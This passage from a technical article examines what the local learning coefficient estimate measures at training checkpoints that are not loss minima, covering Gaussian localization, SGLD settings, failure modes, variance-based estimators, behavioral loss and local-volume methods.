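where w_min is the minimum of the quadratic. The λ log n term has returned, with the regular value λ = d/2. (Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, which makes log t equal to log n minus log log n.) But the leading term now contains the loss at w_min, and the coefficient describes the geometry there. The checkpoint affects only the constant, through its distance from the minimum.

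For the loss w²/2 and the checkpoint w = 1, the exact free energy is tγ/(2(t + γ)) + ½ log(1 + t/γ). As t increases, the first term levels off at γ/2, which is the Gaussian's penalty on samples at a distance of 1 from its centre. The second term keeps growing as ½ log t.

A direction with zero curvature and a nonzero slope g contributes −t²g²/(2γ) to the free energy, and the size of this term grows as t², faster than any logarithmic term. With a loss of 2.6 at the checkpoint, a slope of 0.1 and γ = 200, the linear approximation would make the free energy negative once t passed 104,000. This is impossible for a nonnegative loss, so the approximation must fail before then. With negative curvature κ, the formula breaks down even earlier, when t reaches γ/|κ|.

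Now let γ grow in proportion to t, so that γ = ct. The free energy becomes

F = t [L(w*) − ½ gᵀ(H + cI)⁻¹g] + ½ log det(I + H/c).

The expression in square brackets is the lowest value of the loss plus a quadratic penalty, (c/2)|w − w*|², and the last term is constant. F has no log t term, even if the checkpoint is a true minimum, because the localizing Gaussian narrows as fast as the posterior would. If we had not normalized the Gaussian, F would include an extra (d/2) log(γ/2π), which contains a log t term whose coefficient depends only on the number of parameters. One advantage of this limit is that a large enough c makes H + cI positive definite, so the formula holds at every t even for negative curvatures.

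Other growth rates fill in the picture for a positively curved direction with a nonzero slope:

| Growth of γ | Complexity penalty | Where the samples settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ½ log t + constant | At the minimum |
| √t | ¼ log t + constant | At the minimum |
| ct | Constant | Between the checkpoint and the minimum |
| t² | Approaches 0 | At the checkpoint |

The samples move a distance tg/(tκ + γ), so they stay at a non-critical checkpoint only if γ grows faster than t. But then tκ/γ and the penalty both go to zero. So for a quadratic loss, no rule for increasing γ both keeps the samples at the checkpoint and gives a λ log n term.

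### Theorems and a conjecture for general losses

Lau and colleagues prove the free energy formula for a ball around a local minimum. Besides the conditions in the background section, they assume that the parameter space is compact, that the distribution at every parameter has the same support as the true distribution, and that all the optimal parameters give the same distribution over data.

Their proof does not cover the Gaussian that replaces the ball. For the Gaussian, they derive an expansion of the same form with a coefficient λ̃ in place of λ. They conjecture that λ̃ equals the LLC "given certain conditions on γ", and leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work. Their experiments so far agree with the conjecture.

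A fixed γ is not enough in general. Suppose the loss is again w₁²w₂⁴ and the Gaussian is centred on the global minimum (0, 1). Near that point the loss is close to w₁², so its LLC is 1/2. But the Gaussian also covers the line w₂ = 0, where the loss is equally low and the LLC is 1/4. The Gaussian's penalty at the nearest point on the line is γ/2, which doesn't grow with n, so for large enough n the line dominates and λ̃ = 1/4. This is irrelevant in practice when γ is large. With γ = 200, the line dominates only when ¼ log n exceeds about 100, at a sample size of about e⁴⁰⁰.

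A lower minimum elsewhere is a more serious problem. The two minima in the background section have losses of 0.30 and 0.28 and coefficients of 2 and 6. If they are a distance of 1 apart and we centre a Gaussian with γ = 200 on the first, the posterior shifts to the second at roughly n = 6,800. To keep the posterior at the first minimum for every n, γ must grow at least in proportion to n, but that removes the logarithmic term. So if the integral covers the whole parameter space, no rule for γ makes the conjecture true at such a minimum in the limit of large n. At a finite n there can still be a usable range, which in this example is above about 0.04n but far below n times the typical curvature.

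Elliott and colleagues extend the free energy formula beyond ordinary statistical models. They replace the loss with the regret G(w), the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible. The samples are trajectories, or records of the agent's actions and their results. They are independent but need not share one distribution, because earlier versions of the agent may have generated them. To correct for this, the empirical regret G_n weights each trajectory by the ratio of its probability under w to its probability under the parameters that produced it. The proof assumes that those parameters converge to a point that is inside the parameter space and not optimal.

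The theorem thus relaxes the requirement of one fixed data distribution but still requires a local minimum. It assumes that no possible trajectory earns more than the best expected reward from its starting state. This assumption holds, for example, in a deterministic environment when the model contains an optimal policy.

At a global minimum, this assumption controls random fluctuations as the proof requires. At other local minima, Elliott and colleagues add a version of relatively finite variance. Under this condition, a single trajectory's contributions to the empirical regret at w and at the minimum w₀ differ by an amount whose mean square is at most a constant times G(w) − G(w₀). They note that researchers have to verify this condition at a degenerate local minimum that is not global. The condition cannot hold at a non-critical point, because G(w) − G(w₀) is negative for about half of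 the nearby parameters and a mean square is never negative.

The main obstacle, however, is the geometry described above, not sampling noise. Elliott and colleagues observe that the formula with G in place of G_n holds at every local minimum without the variance condition. Even this noise-free version fails at a non-critical point.

Their treatment of Gaussian localization does not settle the conjecture of Lau and colleagues either. They state that the large-sample limit of their estimator does not depend on the Gaussian's width, because any Gaussian is positive everywhere. Over the whole parameter space, this limit describes the most degenerate global minima, wherever the Gaussian is centred. They also point out that, at any fixed sampling scale, a narrow enough Gaussian keeps all the samples in a chosen neighbourhood with high probability. The result therefore depends on whether we narrow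 the Gaussian before or after increasing t.

*A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) expands a free energy around a centre that need not minimize it. The centre is a state in function space, which describes what the network computes rather than its weights. To second order, the local free energy is the sum of the loss at the current state and a term from Gaussian fluctuations around it. In one limit, the fluctuation term reduces to a log determinant. This is a theorem about non-critical points, but a second-order expansion cannot recover the exponent of a degenerate minimum such as w⁴.

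The derivative of F with respect to t is exactly the average loss under the localized posterior, even if the parameter is not a minimum and the loss is not quadratic. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, proves a general identity for how tempered averages change with β. Applied to the loss, the identity implies that the average loss falls as t grows, at a rate equal to the variance of the loss. Both quantities are defined at any checkpoint, and the LLC estimate is t times the average loss minus the loss at the checkpoint, with the subtraction done first.

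## What the learning-coefficient estimate measures at a training checkpoint

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC at a checkpoint w* from samples of the localized posterior. The estimate is

λ̂(w*) = t (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

where t = nβ is the sampling scale and E is the average over the localized posterior.

At a minimum with multiplicity 1, the free energy is about t L(w*) + λ log t. Its derivative with respect to t is the average loss of the samples, so that average is about L(w*) + λ/t. The estimate subtracts the checkpoint's loss, L(w*), from this average and multiplies the result by t, which gives approximately λ.

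This argument no longer connects the estimate to λ when the checkpoint is not a minimum. A quadratic approximation of the loss shows what the estimate measures instead and how much it depends on the sampler's settings.

### How the sampler works

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. One run of the sampler, called a chain, works as follows:

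1. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a minibatch and compute its loss and gradient at w.
3. Update w ← w − (ε/2)[t × (minibatch gradient) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε z, where ε is the step size and z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, recording the minibatch loss each time.
5. Discard the losses from the start of the chain (the "burn-in"), average the rest, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by t.

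The gradient moves the chain towards lower loss, the γ term pulls it back towards the checkpoint, and the noise spreads it out. If ε is small and the minibatch gradients are accurate enough, the chain's equilibrium distribution is close to the localized posterior. To test the effect of minibatches, Lau and colleagues used a small ReLU network to compare SGLD with a slower sampler that uses full gradients and rejects inaccurate steps. The two gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples.

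Papers differ by a factor of 2 in how they report γ. Here γ is always the precision of the localizing Gaussian, and this convention gives the update in step 3. Hoogland and colleagues start from the same Gaussian but print the update with γ/2 in place of γ. For their two-layer language model, they give γ = 100 in the text but 200 in the table of settings. We use 100, the value Lau and colleagues report for a model of the same design. Cai specifies the Gaussian by its radius h, so γ = 1/h².

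The two-layer model has about 3.4 million parameters. At each checkpoint, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps, with ε = 0.001 and minibatches of 100 sequences. They reset the random seed each time so that every checkpoint used the same batches and noise, which makes the curve smoother. Sampling at all the checkpoints took about 200 GPU hours.

Lau and colleagues recommend β = 1/log n, which gives t = n/log n. Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with their minibatch size of 100, so their t was 100/log 100, or about 21.7. They used this smaller t because a larger one requires a smaller step size, and the chain then needs more steps to explore the same region.

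### The estimate for a quadratic loss

The previous section derived the free energy of a quadratic loss. Differentiating it with respect to t, subtracting the loss at the checkpoint and multiplying by t gives the estimate. A direction with curvature κ and slope g contributes

tκ / (2(tκ + γ)) − t²g²(tκ + 2γ) / (2(tκ + γ)²).

The formula holds when tκ + γ is positive in every direction.

The first term is a soft count of curved directions. It depends only on the ratio of κ to γ/t:

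| Curvature κ | First term |
|---|---|
| 100 γ/t | 0.495 |
| 10 γ/t | 0.45 |
| γ/t | 0.25 |
| 0.1 γ/t | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0 |

If every curvature at a minimum is far above γ/t, each direction adds almost one half to the estimate, so the total is close to the regular value d/2. A direction with curvature far below γ/t adds almost nothing to the estimate, even though it adds one half to the true LLC if its curvature is positive.

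The second term is the effect of the slope, which always lowers the estimate. Its size is easiest to interpret in a direction where κ is far above γ/t. There the total contribution is close to

1/2 − t × g²/(2κ),

and g²/(2κ) is the drop in loss from the checkpoint to the minimum along that direction. The contribution becomes negative once this drop exceeds 1/(2t). For a curvature far below γ/t, the threshold is 1/(4t). At t = 21.7 these thresholds are 0.023 and 0.012, so the checkpoint can be slightly above the minimum in many directions before the slope outweighs the curvature.

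In a flat direction, the first term is zero and the second is −t²g²/γ. If the gradient lies entirely in flat directions, the total reduction is t²/γ times the gradient's squared length. The table compares the settings of Hoogland and colleagues with two alternatives. The last row uses t = n/log n with n = 5 million, the number of sequences Lau and colleagues used to train their version of the model for one epoch.

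| t | γ | γ/t | Reduction from a flat slope g | Reduction for a gradient of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.7 | 100 | 4.6 | 4.7 g² | 0.05 |
| 21.7 | 1 | 0.046 | 470 g² | 4.7 |
| 324,000 | 100 | 0.0003 | 10⁹ g² | 10 million |

An actual estimate could not fall by 10 million, because a nonnegative loss keeps it above −t L(w*), which is about −1 million for a checkpoint with a loss of 3. But the comparison shows that the slope would far outweigh the soft count at the larger t, since the soft count cannot exceed half the number of parameters, or 1.7 million, when all the curvatures are positive.

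The localizing Gaussian can offset negative curvature only down to −γ/t, which is −4.6 with the first row's settings and −0.0003 with the last row's.

The first row's settings also help the chain reach equilibrium quickly. In a flat direction, the pull towards the checkpoint acts over roughly 2/(εγ) steps, which is 20 steps when ε = 0.001 and γ = 100, a tenth of a 200-step chain. With γ = 1, the chain would need 2,000 steps for the pull to have much effect.

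The step size must also satisfy ε(tκ + γ) < 4, or the chain overshoots by more at every step. With ε = 0.001, this allows curvatures up to about 180 at t = 21.7, but only up to about 0.012 at t = 324,000. Allowing curvatures up to 180 at t = 324,000 would require a step size of about 7 × 10⁻⁸, and the pull would then take about 290,000 steps to act.

### What strong localization gives up

A small t and a large γ stabilize the estimate by shrinking the slope term, whether or not the checkpoint is near a minimum. They also remove most of the curvature term. With t = 21.7 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 0.1 contributes only 0.01. At a minimum of the loss, a direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ should contribute 1/4, but with these settings it contributes about 0.006.

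If all the curvatures are well below γ/t, the whole estimate reduces to

(t/2γ) × (sum of the curvatures) − (t²/γ) × |g|².

The sum of the curvatures is the trace of the Hessian, a conventional measure of sharpness. In this regime the estimate contains no information about scaling exponents, so it cannot distinguish a degenerate minimum from an ordinary shallow one.

Hoogland and colleagues have some evidence that their estimates are not simply the Hessian trace. They compared the two in a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learns to fit linear functions from examples in its input. Around step 20,000 the trace began to fall while the LLC estimate was still rising. The LLC estimate also revealed four stage boundaries, and the Hessian statistics revealed only one of them. However, they used equal values of t and γ for this model, so directions counted at half weight at a curvature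 of 1 rather than 4.6. The soft count can also produce such a disagreement without any degenerate structure, because a few very large curvatures can dominate the trace, but each adds at most one half to the LLC estimate.

Even with strong localization, the samples can be far from the checkpoint in total distance. With γ = 100, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. If most of the 3.4 million directions are nearly flat, the samples settle at a distance of about √(3.4 million/100), or 180, from the checkpoint. The slope and curvature at the checkpoint may predict the average loss that far away poorly, so the quadratic formula is more reliable for comparing settings than for predicting the estimate for a real network.

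### Tests against known coefficients

The main evidence that the estimator works comes from deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them. The output is linear in the input, but the loss is a degenerate function of the weights, as in the two-weight network f(x) = abx. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for the smallest LLC among the best parameters of such a network, so estimates can be tested against a known value.

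Lau and colleagues generated random networks with between about 1,000 and 100 million parameters and up to 40 hidden layers. They randomly reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices to make the true parameters more varied. For most network sizes they ran roughly 100 experiments, and for the largest they ran 54. Each chain had 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and they kept only the last tenth. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values across all sizes. The estimates were still accurate when Lau and colleagues trained a network for 50,000 steps with stochastic gradient descent and sampled around the result, instead of starting at a parameter known to be optimal.

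The second test is closer to practice, because nobody knows an exact minimum of a real network's loss. But it is still an easy case, since the training data came from a linear network of the same shape, with almost no noise, and the optimizer could get very close to a global minimum. These conditions don't hold for a language model checkpoint in the middle of a single epoch.

The settings also differed greatly between the tests and the language models. The largest tests used a million samples and γ = 1, which gave a t of about 72,000 and a γ/t of about 0.000014. For the two-layer language model, γ/t was 4.6, more than 300,000 times as large. The tests therefore support the estimator where it counts almost every curved direction fully, but provide little evidence about the regime in which researchers have applied it to language models.

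Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, identify another weakness. Aoyagi's formula gives the minimum LLC over all the optimal parameters, but Lau and colleagues sampled around randomly chosen ones, so the theoretical values were only lower bounds on the coefficients at those points. Hitchcock and Hoogland used later mathematical results on the geometry of deep linear networks to build a benchmark that gives the exact values. It covers "special" parameters, which have the lowest LLC, in networks with up to about 100 million parameters. For "generic" parameters, which are usually less degenerate, the limit is about 10,000 because calculating the exact coefficients becomes too slow in larger networks.

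They tested five samplers, with these results:

- All five could achieve an average error near zero at some step size. For plain SGLD, however, many chains diverged at those step sizes.
- Two variants that adapt the step size for each parameter, one based on the RMSProp optimizer and one on Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less. They also ranked networks by their true LLC more reliably.
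- In the small networks, plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at special parameters but was accurate at generic ones. The two adaptive variants overestimated it at generic parameters, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

They recommend the RMSProp variant of SGLD partly because its failures are easy to notice. In a four-layer language model, it returned invalid numbers when the step size was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates. The true LLC was unknown in that experiment, so they could judge the samplers only by how stable and consistent the estimates were.

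No general proof supports the good results. Existing proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly far from the origin. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when N is at least 2. Earlier theorems imply that the full-gradient version of the sampler eventually diverges on such losses. In practice, the chains usually stay near the starting point long enough to give good estimates, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call the reason an open problem.

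Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of directions that leave the set of optimal parameters, as if the loss were quadratic in each of those directions. A direction in which the loss grows like w⁴ adds less than one half. Such directions never occur in this benchmark but may occur in a transformer.

### Estimates away from minima

In an appendix, Hoogland and colleagues say they expect the estimator to work near a local minimum of the loss, but call it "a priori quite surprising" that it works far from one, because the chains should find directions in which the loss falls. They still obtained stable estimates throughout training when localization was strong enough, and they call the explanation an open problem. They raise the possibility that the estimate describes some other function, which the checkpoint does minimize.

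The quadratic formula gives a simpler explanation for the stability. At the settings used, a gradient of length 1 in flat directions lowers the estimate by only 4.7. The chains move downhill, but the small t and large γ limit how much this changes the estimate.

Their method of choosing γ also favours stable results. They recommend the smallest γ that keeps chains from escaping to better optima. They selected settings by a search at the final checkpoint and then checked some earlier checkpoints, where the same settings can fail. If a researcher raises γ until the estimates look stable, that stability is not independent evidence that the checkpoint is near a minimum.

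In the toy model of Chen and colleagues, the loss stays on long plateaus separated by sudden drops during training, and the LLC estimate jumps upwards at the drops. Chen and colleagues proved that the polygons that organize this process are critical points of the loss. The slope is small near a critical point, so the estimator's success there does not show that it works on the steady slope of a large training run.

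Lau and colleagues trained their two-layer language model from ten different random seeds, and the estimates at the end of training were all very similar and a small fraction of the number of parameters. Hoogland and colleagues found similar curves across five seeds. These results show that the procedure measures something reproducible about a training run, which is enough for detecting changes between checkpoints. They don't show that the estimate is a learning coefficient, since the Hessian trace would probably also be similar across seeds.

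### How the estimate fails

The most obvious failure is a negative estimate, since a true LLC is always positive. Lau and colleagues write that this can happen because the checkpoint is not near a local minimum, or because the chain starts at a local minimum but moves to an area of lower loss. Their experiments with ResNet18, an image classifier, produced a few negative or divergent estimates, which they removed by hand and described as too rare to change the curves. For a language model in the middle of training, negative estimates could be common, and removing them would hide evidence that the checkpoint is not near a local minimum.

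A chain can also escape to a different minimum. Hoogland and colleagues give an example where the localization was too weak and the running estimate dropped as the chain reached lower loss. Ignoring differences in volume, more samples come from near another minimum at distance D once its loss is lower by more than γD²/(2t). For D = 1 and γ = 100, this threshold is 2.3 at t = 21.7, but only 0.00015 at t = 324,000. Escape is therefore unlikely with the settings used for the two-layer model, but almost unavoidable at the larger t if the chain runs for long enough.

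The usual remedies have drawbacks. Lau and colleagues suggest a larger γ, but warn that a very large one overwhelms the gradient and makes the sampler insensitive to local geometry. They also suggest a smaller step size or a shorter chain, which risks too little exploration. When chains run away or blow up, they recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, reducing the step size gradually and lengthening the chain.

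A chain that is too short is harder to detect than a negative estimate. The chain starts at the checkpoint, so its loss starts at the baseline. Near a minimum, the loss then rises towards its equilibrium value, and stopping before it gets there makes the estimate too low. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward trend in the loss can indicate serious underestimation.

A short chain can also keep the samples near the checkpoint, even when γ is too weak to do so. In the ResNet18 experiments on the effect of learning rate, the step size ε was 2 × 10⁻⁷, γ was 1 and each chain had 3,000 steps. The pull towards the checkpoint would take about 10 million steps to act in a flat direction, so it had almost no effect. After k steps, a chain on a constant slope has moved about as far downhill as it would in equilibrium with γ = 2/(εk), which here is about 3,300. A reader who went by the reported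 γ of 1 would greatly overestimate how far these chains explored. Chain length matters more on a slope, where a longer chain gives a lower estimate, than at an exact minimum, where the loss is constant along flat directions.

If the step size is too large, the chain becomes numerically unstable and the estimate is too high or not a number at all. Lau and colleagues recommend checking the acceptance probability, a standard measure of how accurately each step follows the intended distribution, and aiming for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. (They advise a larger step when the value is below this range, but a low value actually calls for a smaller one.)

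### The choice of baseline and a variance-based estimator

Cai measured how much the learning-coefficient estimate at an unconverged checkpoint depends on the loss we subtract. He trained five small networks to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, saved them after every epoch, and sampled around each checkpoint with t = 10,000. He calculated three versions of the estimate from the same samples. The first subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, as usual. The second subtracts the lowest loss along the chain, and the third subtracts the lowest loss that a chain found around the final checkpoint.

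| Epoch | Training loss | Checkpoint baseline | Lowest loss on the chain | Lowest loss near the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 117 | 503 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 91 | 91 |

The usual estimate was negative for the first eight epochs and then rose. The other two estimates fell from each epoch in the table to the next. The choice of baseline alone thus determined whether the network appeared to become more or less complex.

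Using the chain's lowest loss in place of the unknown minimum can make the estimate far too high. In a test with the loss w², noisy loss measurements and t = 10,000, it gave an estimate of 11 instead of about 0.5. The lowest of many noisy measurements is usually too low, and the estimate multiplies that error by t, so an error of 0.001 in the loss becomes an error of 10 in the estimate.

Cai therefore uses an estimator that needs no baseline. It is t² times the variance of the loss over the samples, which Toru Imai proved also converges to λ under the assumptions of singular learning theory. For a quadratic loss, each direction contributes

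½ (tκ/(tκ + γ))² + t²g²γ²/(tκ + γ)³.

The slope also affects the variance estimate, but its term is positive. In a flat direction, a slope raises the variance estimate by t²g²/γ and lowers the usual estimate by the same amount. At epoch 1, the variance estimate was 1,385 and the usual estimate was −3,161.

Minibatch noise also adds to the variance, because the same network gives different losses on different minibatches. Cai's correction evaluates each sampled network on 512 separate minibatches, estimates the noise from how much the results differ, and subtracts it. In the w² test, the raw variance gave 6.8 and the corrected value was 0.58, close to the 0.55 expected for that step size.

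The correction reversed one of the trends in the digit classifiers. Between epochs 40 and 100, the raw variance estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. Noise made up 77.5% of the raw value at epoch 40. Cai repeated the measurement with four widths of the localizing Gaussian. The early fall and late rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and width, though their size varied greatly with the width.

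This pattern is reproducible, but it may not reflect curvature or degeneracy. When Cai removed the part of the loss variation that a straight slope explains, the late rise disappeared. He therefore uses the term "learning coefficient" only for a stationary checkpoint in the limit of large t. The experiments cover only one small architecture and one data set, but the same caution applies to a language model, where the slope lasts throughout training.

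### Checks to ask for

A reader can judge an LLC estimate from an unconverged checkpoint by looking for the following:

1. The values of t, γ, the step size and the chain length, with the convention for γ. Together they give γ/t, the curvature at which a direction counts at half weight, and show whether γ or the chain length limited the exploration.
2. The loss along the chains at early, middle and late checkpoints. It should level off after the burn-in. The report should also say how many chains the researchers discarded and why.
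3. An estimate of the slope term. Multiplying gradients from two independent minibatches entry by entry and adding the results gives an unbiased estimate of |g|², without the noise that inflates the length of a single minibatch gradient. If t²|g|²/γ is comparable to the changes in the LLC estimate, those changes may come from the slope.
4. Results for several values of t and γ. The absolute values will change, but a claim that one checkpoint is more degenerate than another should survive over a reasonable range.
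5. A comparison with the Hessian trace. If the two curves have the same shape, the estimate adds little to an ordinary measure of sharpness.
6. A test on a model whose LLC is known, with the same t and γ as the language model. Accuracy at t = 72,000 and γ = 1 is weak evidence about an estimate made at t = 21.7 and γ = 100.

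## Choosing a function that the checkpoint does minimize

A Gaussian term that pulls samples towards the checkpoint limits how far they move towards lower loss, but the gradient of the loss at the checkpoint is still nonzero. We can instead keep the checkpoint and replace the loss with a function that the checkpoint does minimize. The usual choice measures how much a perturbed network's outputs differ from the checkpoint's, because this difference is zero at the checkpoint and never negative.

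### The behavioral loss

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this function the behavioral loss. For a checkpoint w* and N inputs x, it is

L_B(w) = (1/N) Σ |f_w(x) − f_w*(x)|²,

where f_w(x) is the network's output. For language models they suggest the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which is the average of log p(y|x, w*) − log p(y|x, w) when y follows the checkpoint's own predictions. Both versions use the inputs in the data but ignore the correct answers.

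We can see the difference in the earlier model, a normal distribution with mean w and variance 1, whose excess loss is w²/2. Training has stopped at w* = 1, before reaching the minimum at w = 0. The KL divergence from the checkpoint's distribution to the distribution at w is (w − 1)²/2. Between w = 0.5 and w = 1.5, we compare the length of the set of parameters with loss at most L(1) + ε to the length of the set with divergence at most ε.

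| ε | Length of the low-loss set | Length of the low-divergence set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5001 | 0.028 |
| 0.000001 | 0.500001 | 0.0028 |

The first length approaches a constant, so the loss has no useful exponent at w* = 1. The second is 2√(2ε), so the divergence has exponent 1/2, the regular value for one parameter. We can sample from exp(−t(w − 1)²/2) without a localizing Gaussian. The average divergence is then 1/(2t), and multiplying it by t gives exactly 1/2 for every t.

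Researchers studying influence functions, which estimate how a network would change if one example were removed from its training data, used the same approach earlier. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out that retraining an unconverged network mostly shows the effect of training for longer. They therefore replace the training objective with one that the final parameters minimize. The new objective uses a Bregman divergence, which is the loss minus its linear approximation at the checkpoint's outputs. For the cross-entropy loss of language models, this is exactly the KL divergence above.

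*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that the new objective, which includes a penalty on squared distance from the checkpoint, is well defined for incompletely trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, observes that the divergence and the penalty are both nonnegative and both vanish at the checkpoint, so the checkpoint minimizes the objective. The objective still relies on the penalty's Gaussian-style pull, because the divergence does not hold the weights in place along directions that leave the outputs unchanged.

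### An exponent that hardly varies

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the exponent of the behavioral loss is at least as large as that of the training loss, because matching every output is a stricter condition than matching the average loss. This inequality can fail when the model cannot fit its targets. Suppose a model outputs w² for every input and every target is −1. The squared error, (w² + 1)², has its minimum at w = 0 and rises as 2w² nearby, so its exponent λ is 1/2. The behavioral loss relative to w = 0 is w⁴, so its exponent is 1/4. If the checkpoint reproduces the true distribution exactly, the KL divergence equals the excess loss and the exponents agree.

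A more serious limitation is that the exact exponent would almost certainly be the same for an early checkpoint and a late one. The Hessian of the KL divergence at the checkpoint is the Fisher information matrix. If a network's outputs are analytic functions of its weights, this matrix has the same rank r at almost every parameter, for a given set of inputs. Near such a parameter, we can choose coordinates so that r of them determine the outputs and the rest have no effect. The divergence is then quadratic in r directions and flat in the others, so the exponent is r/2.

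The useful information is therefore at a finite tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues define a learning coefficient at loss scale ε, λ(ε) = ε d log V(ε)/dε, without taking ε to zero. Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. At large ε the quartic term dominates and λ(ε) is about 1/4, while at very small ε the quadratic term dominates and λ(ε) is about 1/2. They put the crossover at ε = c^(1/4), but the two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴. They call twice the behavioral λ(ε) the effective parameter count. They leave the choice of ε open but suggest, for example, using the variation between networks trained from different seeds.

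*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) defines a related measure that does respond to the task, the "behavioral recovery rank". They project the learned weights onto the k eigenvectors of the behavioral Hessian with the largest eigenvalues. The rank is the smallest k that restores a chosen level of performance.

Student networks of various widths learned to imitate a fixed teacher network. Each extra neuron, which added 21 parameters, raised the rank by 10.8 while the student was narrower than the teacher, but by only 1.7 once the student was wider. On handwritten digits, the rank kept growing with width. Both settings are small. The rank also depends on the coordinates, because rescaling ReLU neurons changes the leading eigenvectors even when the function stays the same.

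### The local volume of a trained network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures the volume V(ε) itself instead of its exponent. It uses a region called a star domain, which contains all the parameters that can be reached from a checkpoint in a straight line without the average KL divergence exceeding a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. The region's local volume is the probability that a random draw from the network's initialization distribution lands inside it.

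The basic estimator for a network with d parameters works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction from the checkpoint.
2. Find the distance at which the divergence reaches the cutoff, by binary search.
3. Integrate the initialization density along the ray up to that distance, weighting each distance r by r^(d−1) because the rays spread apart.
4. Average over the directions and multiply by the surface area of the unit sphere.

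The average is unbiased, but in high dimensions almost all of it comes from rare, very long rays. For an ellipsoid, a typical squared radius is close to the harmonic mean of the squared semi-axes, whereas the volume depends on their geometric mean. If half the semi-axes have length 1 and half have length 100, a typical ray has length 1.4, but a ball with the same volume has radius 10. With 4,810 parameters, the volume estimate from a typical ray is then too small by more than 4,000 orders of magnitude.

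Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error with importance sampling. They multiply each random direction by a determinant-1 matrix P that favours flat directions, then correct for the bias by dividing the sample by the d-th power of the stretched vector's length. For an ellipsoid, the ideal P is proportional to the inverse square root of the Hessian and makes every sample exact. For large networks, they build P from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already stores. The estimate is still effectively a lower bound. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of k is at most 1/k, so larger estimates are better among estimators of this kind.

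They tested three networks:

| Network | Parameters | Data for the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 4,810 | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt Atto image classifier | 3.4 million | 1,024 images |
| Pythia 31M language model | 31 million | 20 text sequences (10,926 tokens) |

The estimated probability for Pythia was 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 39 bits per parameter. A weight stored at full precision takes only 32 bits, so either the true volume is much larger than estimated, or many trained weights lie far in the tails of the initialization distribution.

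The volume of Pythia fell throughout training, rapidly at first and then smoothly. For the image classifier, Scherlis and Belrose also trained a "poisoned" version, rewarded for doing badly on a held-out set. The poisoned version had the larger volume for much of training, but its volume fell below the normal version's at around 30,000 steps, when the validation loss and the loss on the held-out set also diverged strongly. The method thus orders unconverged checkpoints consistently, although nobody knows how close its estimates are to the true volumes.

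The estimated volume's dependence on the cutoff ε is less informative. For Pythia, the estimate scaled roughly as ε^(d/2), as it would for a quadratic function with no flat directions. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the KL divergence is less singular than the loss, or that the Gaussian smooths out the flat directions. The scaling could also come from the estimator. If the divergence grows quadratically along each sampled ray, a cutoff 100 times larger makes every radius 10 times longer. Each sample's volume then grows by a factor of 10^d, even if most directions are flat, as long as the initialization density changes little over those distances.

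Scherlis and Belrose argue that the KL divergence lets them study networks far from local minima "without an ad-hoc localizing term". The slope no longer requires such a term, because no nearby parameter has a negative divergence, but flat directions still need a limit. Some pixels in the digit images are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value, and the ordinary volume is infinite. The initialization Gaussian limits the volume in those directions, as γ would, but it is less arbitrary because the network's designers chose its width and centre before training.

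The star domain also keeps the neighbourhood local, so it can exclude settings that compute the same function as the one at its centre. In the network f(x) = abx, the settings (1, 6) and (2, 3) are equivalent because ab is 6 at both. The straight line between them passes through (1.5, 4.5), where ab is 6.75. With unit noise and inputs of mean square 1, the divergence there is 0.28, so a cutoff of 0.01 excludes (2, 3) from the neighbourhood of (1, 6).

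Later tests of the method were discouraging. EleutherAI, the research group that developed it, found that networks with ReLU and GELU activations had similar local volumes but learned modular addition differently. In a second follow-up, EleutherAI used local volume to detect anomalous inputs. Treating small volumes as suspicious scored 0.38 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.76 for the best method based on activations. The group also got mediocre results in detecting deliberately misaligned models, and has no plans to continue this work.

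### What happens to the accuracy term

If we replace the loss with the divergence from the checkpoint, the misfit term in the free energy formula is zero at the checkpoint by construction, leaving only the complexity term, λ log n.

If the two minima from the background section have behavioral exponents equal to their learning coefficients, 2 and 6, their new free energies are 2 log n and 6 log n. The simpler solution then has the lower free energy at every n, so the switch at 1,457 samples disappears. The two free energies also come from different functions, each built around its own checkpoint, so their difference is not a log ratio of posterior probabilities.

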